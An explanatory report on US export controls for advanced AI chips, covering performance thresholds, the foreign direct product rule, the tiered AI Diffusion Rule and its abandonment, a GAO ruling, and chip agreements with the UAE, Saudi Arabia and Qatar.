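# Country-by-country approval of AI chip exports

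## What is country-by-country approval of AI chip shipments?

Country-by-country approval is a form of export control on advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Permission to ship them to a country depends on whether that country's government has accepted certain terms or US officials have made a finding about the country. The United States could instead apply a single rule to every destination, divide the world into a few tiers, or require that American buyers be served first. Since May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would drop the tiered system it had inherited, US policy has moved towards treating countries individually, though never in a pure form.

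The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of these approvals. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. According to BIS in the Federal Register (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. A cloud company in Singapore that resells its servers to a buyer in a neighbouring country can therefore need US permission, just as the original seller did.

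### Which chips the rules cover

BIS does not control chips by brand name. It sets performance thresholds, and the main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The result is added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used.

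The H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, makes a convenient example. Nvidia lists its top speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. BIS counts only the speed on dense data, which is half as high: 1,979 trillion, a figure that the cloud vendor Spheron also gives in *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. The calculation is then:

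TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast and the bit length doubles, so the answer is the same.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS also controls chips below this threshold if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density", which is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres, of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 is therefore controlled if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. A parallel entry in the regulations covers computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips, so building a controlled chip into a server does not exempt it.

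### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. A chip can go from Taiwan to a server factory in a second country and then to a data centre in a third without entering the United States. US jurisdiction over such a chip rests mainly on the foreign direct product rule.

That rule, in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has two parts. One concerns how the chip was made. A foreign-made chip qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Testing machines count as essential equipment, so a single machine can be enough. According to the law firm Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced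 Chips to China* (2025), BIS now tells companies to presume that any chip was made with at least one qualifying US tool.

The other part is the chip's destination. Until January 2025, the rule covered advanced chips only when the seller knew, or had reason to know, that they were going to certain groups of countries or to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS then extended it to all destinations. The November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

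A sale can fall under the EAR without needing a licence. For example, the EAR covers an H100 sent from Taiwan to an ordinary commercial buyer in Germany, but the seller can generally ship it without applying for a licence. The same chip bound for a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia has needed a licence since November 2026. The exporter has to establish first whether US rules apply, and then what they require for that destination, buyer and use.

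A separate provision, the de minimis rule, covers foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. Companies do get these tests wrong, and the penalties can be large. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German manufacturer Bosch over German-made sensors and software that went to the Chinese company Huawei. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's survey, traces the case to equipment in the German plants that was a product of US technology.

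### From designer to data centre

A typical sale passes through several companies. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, which makes the chip. A packaging and testing company encloses the chip and checks that it works. A server maker then mounts several chips in one machine. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 through partners, in servers of four or eight chips, and in its own eight-chip system. The server may pass through a distributor before it reaches the company that runs the data centre, and that company may rent the computing power to customers in another country.

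Each of these companies knows different things about the final buyer. A foundry knows the chip's designer but may never learn who ends up with the chip, while a server maker or distributor sees the order but has little control after the machine ships. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has responded by placing duties at several points in the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packagers. According to Morrison Foerster, those rules require a foundry to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the foundry overcomes the presumption in another permitted way. The November 2026 rule also places duties on data centres that rent out computing power.

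### Licences, exceptions and review policies

An export licence is government permission for a particular export. The exporter applies to BIS and describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. BIS and other agencies review the application on a timetable set by law, and they can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

A licence exception lets the exporter ship without applying for a licence, as long as the transaction meets conditions written into the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule, the tiered US rule of January 2025, included one for small orders. It limited each buyer to a total processing performance (TPP) equal to about 1,700 H100s per calendar year. The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, still required exporters to give notice before a shipment with a total TPP of 3,200,000, or roughly 200 H100s. Such an exception saves time for the exporter and the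 regulator, but it leaves the exporter to judge whether the buyer qualifies, and a buyer with several shell companies can try to claim the allowance more than once.

When an export needs a licence, officials assess the application under one of three review policies. They expect to grant the licence under a presumption of approval, unless they find a reason not to, and to refuse it under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, they start with neither expectation.

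The policy for reviewing licence applications can matter as much to an exporter as the licence requirement itself. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy on sales to China of the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The licence requirement stayed in place, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more willing to apply when they have some chance of approval. The number of countries for which exporters need licences is therefore a poor guide to how many chips those countries will receive.

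### Four ways to control the same chip

One rule can apply to all destinations. A strict version would require a licence for every export, while a loose one would let exporters ship freely to any country not under an arms embargo. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an analysis from a US research institute, considered both. A strict rule might keep more computing power under US control, but it would also restrict exports to Japan and the Netherlands, whose help Washington needs to limit sales of chip-making equipment to China. A loose rule would please exporters but leave smuggling routes through third countries open.

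Tiered licensing sorts all countries into a few groups and gives each group fixed rules and limits. An exporter can look up a destination and know roughly which rules apply, and officials do not have to design a policy for each government. The drawback is that very different countries get identical terms. The AI Diffusion Rule placed both India and Poland in its middle group, with the same basic ceiling on chip imports, although India was likely to reach it far sooner.

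Country-by-country approval lets officials fit the terms to each country's risks and ask for something in return. The main practical objection is that it takes a great deal of work. The Carnegie Endowment analysis, written before most of the rules and agreements of 2025 and 2026 existed, predicted that an administration relying on bilateral deals would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than its staff could handle. It recommended a revised tier system instead.

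A domestic-priority rule instead bases permission on supply at home. Chips may go abroad only once buyers in the exporting country have had the chance to buy them, or have received them. The rule could therefore block sales to a trusted ally during a shortage and, in theory, allow sales to a less trusted country during a glut, unless another rule prevented them.

The legal text does not always show which design a government has chosen. A worldwide licence requirement can lead to a near-total ban if officials deny applications by default, or to a series of bargains if they offer relief to governments that make concessions. A Carnegie Endowment paper pointed out that the legal step is the same in both cases.

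### Negotiated terms and named countries

Country-by-country approval itself takes two forms, and they affect buyers quite differently.

Under negotiated terms, the buyer's government offers assurances about the security of data centres, the use of the chips or their resale, and the United States makes access easier in return. The bargain can also cover tariffs, military spending or investment in China. An exporter's sale may then depend on talks in which the exporter has no part.

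Under a list of named countries, US officials decide which destinations require a licence, and no foreign government has to agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that chips sent there face an unacceptable risk of diversion to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting senior officials. Exporters deal with BIS, one application at a time.

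A list usually adds a restriction, while negotiated terms usually loosen an existing one. A government whose country is put on a list therefore has a new reason to negotiate.

A named list can also look much like a tier, because the EAR already sort countries into lettered and numbered groups. They differ in why a country is included. Country Group D:5, for example, is made up of arms-embargoed countries, including China. Cambodia left that group in February 2026 because the State Department had removed it from the list of arms-embargoed destinations, a decision that did not depend on AI chips. The November rule, by contrast, names its five countries because of a finding about chip diversion.

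Most rules combine these designs, so "country-by-country" usually describes only the part of a rule that depends on a single destination. The AI Diffusion Rule was tiered, but a government in the middle group could double its country's ceiling by signing an agreement with Washington. The January 2026 policy on China applies to specific destinations but also gives domestic buyers priority by requiring the exporter to certify that its sales will not delay American orders. The November 2026 rule uses the older country groups, adds five named countries, and exempts shipments there to companies with US headquarters if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

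### Timeline

Most of these dates come from the rules, starting with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and from Miller & Chevalier. The December 2025 announcement appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), and Quartz (2026) reported the May 2026 guidance.

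- **October 2022:** BIS introduces controls on advanced computing chips for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the licence requirement to more countries, including Gulf and Central Asian states.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS publishes due diligence rules for foundries and packagers.
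- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration issues its AI Action Plan, which promotes AI exports to allies.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS adopts case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China.
- **Early 2026:** US officials draft a worldwide permit requirement.
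- **31 May 2026:** BIS restates that companies with headquarters in China need licensed sales wherever they operate.
- **July 2026:** BIS issues a rule giving the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment.
- **19 November 2026:** The November 2026 rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

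## How did the tiered rule of January 2025 work, and why was it dropped?

The AI Diffusion Rule set default export terms for every country. The Biden administration released it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, under the formal title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". According to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a copy of the official notice, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, though they could use some of the new licence exceptions straight away. The limits on each country were never applied in practice, because the Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. Supporters' and critics' claims about what those limits would have done are therefore predictions.

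### A licence for every destination

Before the rule, exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East, according to *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* by Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins. The new rule required a licence for every destination, even Canada and Britain. BIS then relaxed the requirement for most buyers, depending on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The details below come from the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

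Eighteen allies received the easiest terms. Ten were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. A company both located and headquartered within this group could buy any number of chips under a licence exception. The buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced AI models. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless stated that no restrictions applied to these sales.

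The most restricted tier covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would review applications to export there under a presumption of denial. The same presumption applied to companies from these places when they operated abroad, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

Countries on neither of BIS's lists fell into a middle group, which included India, Brazil, the Gulf states, Poland, and most of the other EU members not among the 18. A separate exception for manufacturing let chips pass through a privately owned server factory in a middle-group country without a licence if the final customers were eligible.

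### Limits for the middle group

BIS expressed the limits in TPP, which this table also converts into approximate numbers of H100s.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after assurances from the buyer's government | Up to 1,580 million per country | 100,000 |
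| National validated end user | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group | Depends on the company |

Small orders did not count towards a country's limit. The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. But even if most orders are small, a few large data centres can account for most of a country's computing power, and the limits would have affected those buyers. The annual allowance belonged to the ultimate parent company, so its subsidiaries had to share it. Exporters could not see each other's sales, so the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance.

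For a larger order, the exporter had to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to that country since the start of 2025 reached the limit, and would refuse applications after that.

Data centre operators could avoid the country limit by becoming validated end users, buyers that BIS had vetted in advance and that did not need a licence for each shipment. National status was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but it covered only one country at a time. Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and it let them build in many countries. Companies with universal status had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the allied group and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least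 half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore place up to 250,000 of them outside the group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country.

Under the rule, a Polish company could have bought 1,500 H100s in a year without a licence. An order for 10,000 would have needed a licence and used up about a fifth of Poland's limit of 50,000. An order for 60,000 would have exceeded that limit. But as a national validated end user, the company could have held about 100,000 by the end of 2025, none of which would have counted against the limit.

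The rule's best-known number, the basic limit for each country, applied to large buyers that BIS had not vetted, so it did not cap the total number of chips a country could have. A single validated company could eventually hold more than six times the basic limit for its whole country, and a country could have several such companies.

Vetted operators had to meet "FedRAMP High", the strictest US government security standard for cloud services, and pay for an outside assessment every year. The server area could have no windows and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to report their chips twice a year, avoid ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. A national validated end user had to show it could verify that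 its chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

### Bargaining inside the tiers

A middle-group government had to reach its own agreement with Washington to double its country's limit. The White House said these agreements would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with U.S. policies. BIS created a list for countries that had given assurances, but it was empty when the rule came out.

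Agreements mattered even more for national validated end users. Under the guidelines, a company from the middle group was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose its status if either government withdrew. (A looser passage said only that BIS "may" seek assurances before granting the status.) BIS could also add requirements based on the risks of the location. Access for a large operator in India or the Gulf would therefore have depended on diplomacy as well as the operator's own security.

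Unlike in an open-ended negotiation, a government knew before talks began that an agreement could at most double its basic limit. Its companies could also look up their own allowances for each quarter.

### The arguments for and against

In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS argued that a three-year plan would make the system more predictable for industry. BIS set no country allocations beyond 2027 and planned to review later ones annually. An exporter could still estimate how much of a country's allocation remained, which is hard to do when the limit depends on unfinished talks.

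The limits also had an enforcement purpose. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as an admission that officials cannot police every buyer. With fewer surplus chips abroad, fewer could reach China. A second CSIS paper, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, points to purchases through intermediaries, since most non-Chinese companies abroad had been able to buy controlled chips without a licence and could pass them on. Together with the new checks on chip foundries, the worldwide licence requirement would have closed most of these routes. Vetted companies could also buy far more chips than others, which gave operators a commercial reason to improve their security.

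The rule met broad opposition. Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks, calls Nvidia the most notable corporate critic. Nvidia complained that the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the senators objected to the burden on US companies and warned that buyers would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or build their own technology.

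The seriousness of that risk depended on how many competitive chips China could spare for export. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favours strict controls, notes that the Chinese military kept buying Nvidia chips even as it used more Huawei processors. FDD attributes this to a lack of high-end alternatives at home. If so, Chinese suppliers would have struggled to fill large foreign orders in 2025, though this might have changed during the three years that the limits covered.

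On the day the rule was released, two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, issued a joint statement expressing concern about its restrictions on some EU member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, because a German company could buy chips freely at home while a Polish competitor could not.

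Defenders of the rule could point out that small orders were exempt, that companies from the 18 allies could build data centres in Poland, and that the Polish government could negotiate a higher limit, all of which would have softened the effect on supply. But the United States would still have ranked some allies below others, and the Trump administration later made the same objection.

### The announcement of May 2025

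On 13 May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Kharon reported that BIS also argued the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". According to Hawkins, the administration also disliked the rule's complexity.

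BIS promised in a press release to formally rescind and replace the rule, but removing a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations takes a further rule, which BIS did not issue for another 18 months. In July 2025 the news site Semafor reported, in *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, that there might be no replacement. Hawkins found that officials drafted one twice but put neither version into effect. Meanwhile the worldwide licence requirement, the country limits and the validated end-user programme stayed in the regulations, so an exporter shipping H100s to Brazil without a licence was relying on a promise that BIS would take no action.

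### The GAO decision of May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether BIS could do this by press release under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has a period in which it can use special procedures to reject the rule.

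On 12 May 2026, GAO held in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935) that the policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. GAO found nothing final to review in the planned rescission because the department had not taken the formal steps to carry it out.

The Commerce Department argued that the press release merely opened a longer process and told the public how BIS would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because the instruction to staff was not a draft, BIS had not invited comments on it, and it applied to every company that the rule covered.

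GAO also had to explain why it had treated some earlier enforcement policies differently. In 2018, for example, it found that a Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings did not need to go to Congress, because the memo shifted prosecutors' priorities without changing anyone's legal duties. The distinction is narrow, since the AI Diffusion Rule also remained unchanged on paper. GAO treated the two cases differently because BIS had set aside a whole regulation for everyone, with no end date before the eventual rescission. The Commerce Department had weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

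The decision did not order BIS to start enforcing the rule, and GAO took no position on whether the tiers were good policy. Warren had the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. Congress could reject the non-enforcement policy by joint resolution, but the law firm Pillsbury explains that the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. Pillsbury also warned that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that no valid measure exempted companies from it.

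### Did Chinese-owned buyers abroad need a licence?

Less than three weeks after the GAO decision, a second dispute broke out over the same press release. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in a country such as Malaysia. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement in January 2025, for the most powerful chips, from the section of the regulations on particular users to the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, without making clear whether the older requirement, which was now part of that rule, still applied.

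An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026 and titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" argued that the licence requirement had lapsed. On this reading, a server maker could legally have sold Nvidia's best chips, then the Blackwell series, to the Chinese company Alibaba in most countries outside China. The memo spread quickly through the US government. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance stating that the requirement had never lapsed. BIS reasoned that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements did not cover this one, because it was older than the rule.

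The trade lawyers Howard Liu (2026) interviewed for the South China Morning Post article *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. According to Hawkins, some Trump officials and export control specialists believed instead that the requirement had not been in effect until that Sunday. The GAO decision gives them some support, since it had just described the non-enforcement policy as a "blanket" one that applied to all parties. However, GAO was not considering Chinese-owned buyers in particular, and the requirement never left the regulations. The disagreement is over how far exporters could rely on the promise of May 2025, and BIS could have prevented it by adding one sentence to the press release.

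Nobody has shown how many chips went through the gap, if any did. Karen Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quoted one unnamed industry source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" bought the chips in large numbers. FDD pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but the region was also building many data centres for other customers. Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place, and that some companies had kept applying for licences to supply Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia could not have used the gap for its own shipments, because a separate Commerce Department letter required it to obtain licences. The company said its partners had also acted as though the requirement still applied.

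The guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had, a concession that FDD wanted BIS to reverse.

It also left unclear whether the due diligence rules for foundries still mattered, since their presumption has little effect unless a foundry then needs a licence to supply the chips. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, said BIS had arguably nullified the foundry checks by not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. BIS denied this as well. BIS did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, when, according to Morrison Foerster, it restored the earlier licence requirements by country group.

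## What have individual governments agreed to in return for chips?

In the spring of 2025, press reports suggested that the Trump administration might drop the tiers and negotiate access to chips one country at a time. The Carnegie Endowment analysis of 8 May 2025 called this "bilateral horse-trading". A week later, President Trump announced an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia reached its own agreement in November 2025, and Qatar in November 2026.

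Carnegie saw some merit in bargaining, especially with the Gulf states. Washington could ask them to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, and could ask India to lower trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and gas, and crack down on chip smuggling. But officials might misjudge what the chips were worth, and either hand over an important technology for something minor, such as extra purchases of American soybeans, or ask for so much that buyers turned to China. The precedent was also discouraging, since the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE government.

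### The UAE agreement of May 2025

In March 2025, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also promised in the AI agreement that May to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to guard against the diversion of American technology.

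In return, Washington would support a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the two governments would also streamline the process by which UAE funds invest in the United States.

G42 would build the campus and run it with several US companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, saying American companies would operate the data centres. The computing power would go only to US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers, and the two governments would work on stricter customer identity checks. In his *Statement on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), Yousef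 Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners. These statements did not settle who would own the chips.

The official announcements also did not give a number of chips. The figure that circulated came from unnamed sources who told Reuters they expected the UAE to be able to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, starting in 2025, according to the Arab Times.

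### From announcement to licence

The May agreement was a framework, and exporters still needed licences for the Gulf, as they had since 2023. The two governments gave themselves 30 days to set up a working group. American companies were the first to benefit. Microsoft said it had received licences in September 2025 to ship Nvidia chips to its own data centres in the UAE.

The U.S. Department of Commerce did not authorise sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, until 19 November 2025, six months after the announcement. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave no reason for the delay. *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed*, in the newsletter Middle East AI News, noted that the final agreements had taken longer than many expected, and linked the Saudi one to a White House policy of pairing looser export controls with investment.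 This suggests that officials were still settling investment as well as security terms, though it does not prove that either caused the delay.

The statement was also unclear about quantity. It gave "both companies" approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s), which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from an emailed version that the limit was 35,000 each, or 70,000 in total.

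Both approvals came with security and reporting requirements. BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements when the department announced the sales, so some details may not have been settled.

Delivery took even longer. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026, a year after the campus announcement, that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to come online during 2026. In August, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* reported a deployment of 16,000 chips by Aleria, another Emirati company, which was also planning a data centre in the United States.

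### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi agreement is similar, but its published terms are less detailed. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion when he visited Washington that November, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*.

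Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI on 18 November and a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership" the next day, just as the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain. The partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors. It also uses Saudi Arabia's advantages in land, energy and location to develop data centres for customers at home and abroad, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025). AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, warned that the lofty language might make the visit seem to have produced "agreements to make agreements".

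The visit covered much more than chips, so nobody outside the talks can tell what Saudi Arabia gave in return for the chips in particular. Bronson (2025), in *The pomp, circumstance, benefits, and costs of the trillion-dollar US-Saudi Investment Summit*, mentions the sale of F-35 fighter jets, and the House committee lists civil nuclear cooperation.

The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that Humain planned to deploy up to 600,000 units of Nvidia's latest technology over three years. The 35,000 chips approved for export to it would cover about 6% of that, although Humain was also expanding into American data centres, where it would not need an export licence.

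By August 2026 Humain was serving customers from a Saudi data centre with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A Saudi state-owned company can therefore host the equipment while an American company uses most of the computing power.

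### How the UAE's terms improved in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes NATO members and other allies and qualifies for more licence exceptions. For AI chips, the new group mattered less than a list that BIS published with it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that BIS kept the licence requirement for the country as a whole and exempted these recipients:

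- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. A server maker could sell to G42 through an unlisted distributor in Dubai without a licence, but would need one if G42 meant to hand the servers to an unlisted Emirati company. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs criticised press reports that said the rule made these goods licence-free for the UAE in general.

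Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also announced it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

In November 2025 G42 was allowed to buy the equivalent of 35,000 chips, while the July rule sets no limit. BIS said that G42 and Core42 would have to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status, but did not say what becoming a US company would involve. Under a stricter note in the regulatory text, the exemption expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

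BIS justified the change partly on security grounds, such as the UAE's own export controls and its work with a US export control officer stationed there. But it also cited Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the wider chip access as a reward for that help.

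The UAE is the only member of Country Group A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of sensitive goods. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group.

### Qatar's allocation

Qatar's agreement came with the clearest numbers. On 23 November 2026 the department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's current term.)

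| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pledge | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later nearly $1 trillion | Partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion |
| Chips for the national AI company | G42: up to 35,000 in November 2025, no stated limit from July 2026 | Humain: up to 35,000 in November 2025 | QAI: up to 100,000 through 2028 |
| Chips for US companies' data centres | Eight companies exempt from licensing since July 2026 | No figure in the November 2025 announcement | Up to 200,000 through 2028 |
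| Security terms in official announcements | Customer checks, protection against diversion, closer alignment with US rules | Security and reporting requirements | Controls on physical and remote access, customer checks |

Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) contrasts Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 each for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. This exaggerates the gap, because Qatar's total covers more than two years and mostly serves American operators, while the earlier Saudi and UAE figures were first approvals for one company in each country. The figure of 200,000 chips for Israel is Nvidia's account of what its partners plan to use by 2030, not a quantity that two governments agreed on.

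### Export-control promises without a chip quota

Some governments have tightened their own controls without getting an allocation of chips. Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to *U.S. AI Chip Policy* by the law firm Baker Botts. US officials were reportedly drafting limits on sales to Malaysia and Thailand at the time, so Malaysia had good reason to show that it could police the trade itself. India also told exporters of sensitive goods to set up compliance programmes.

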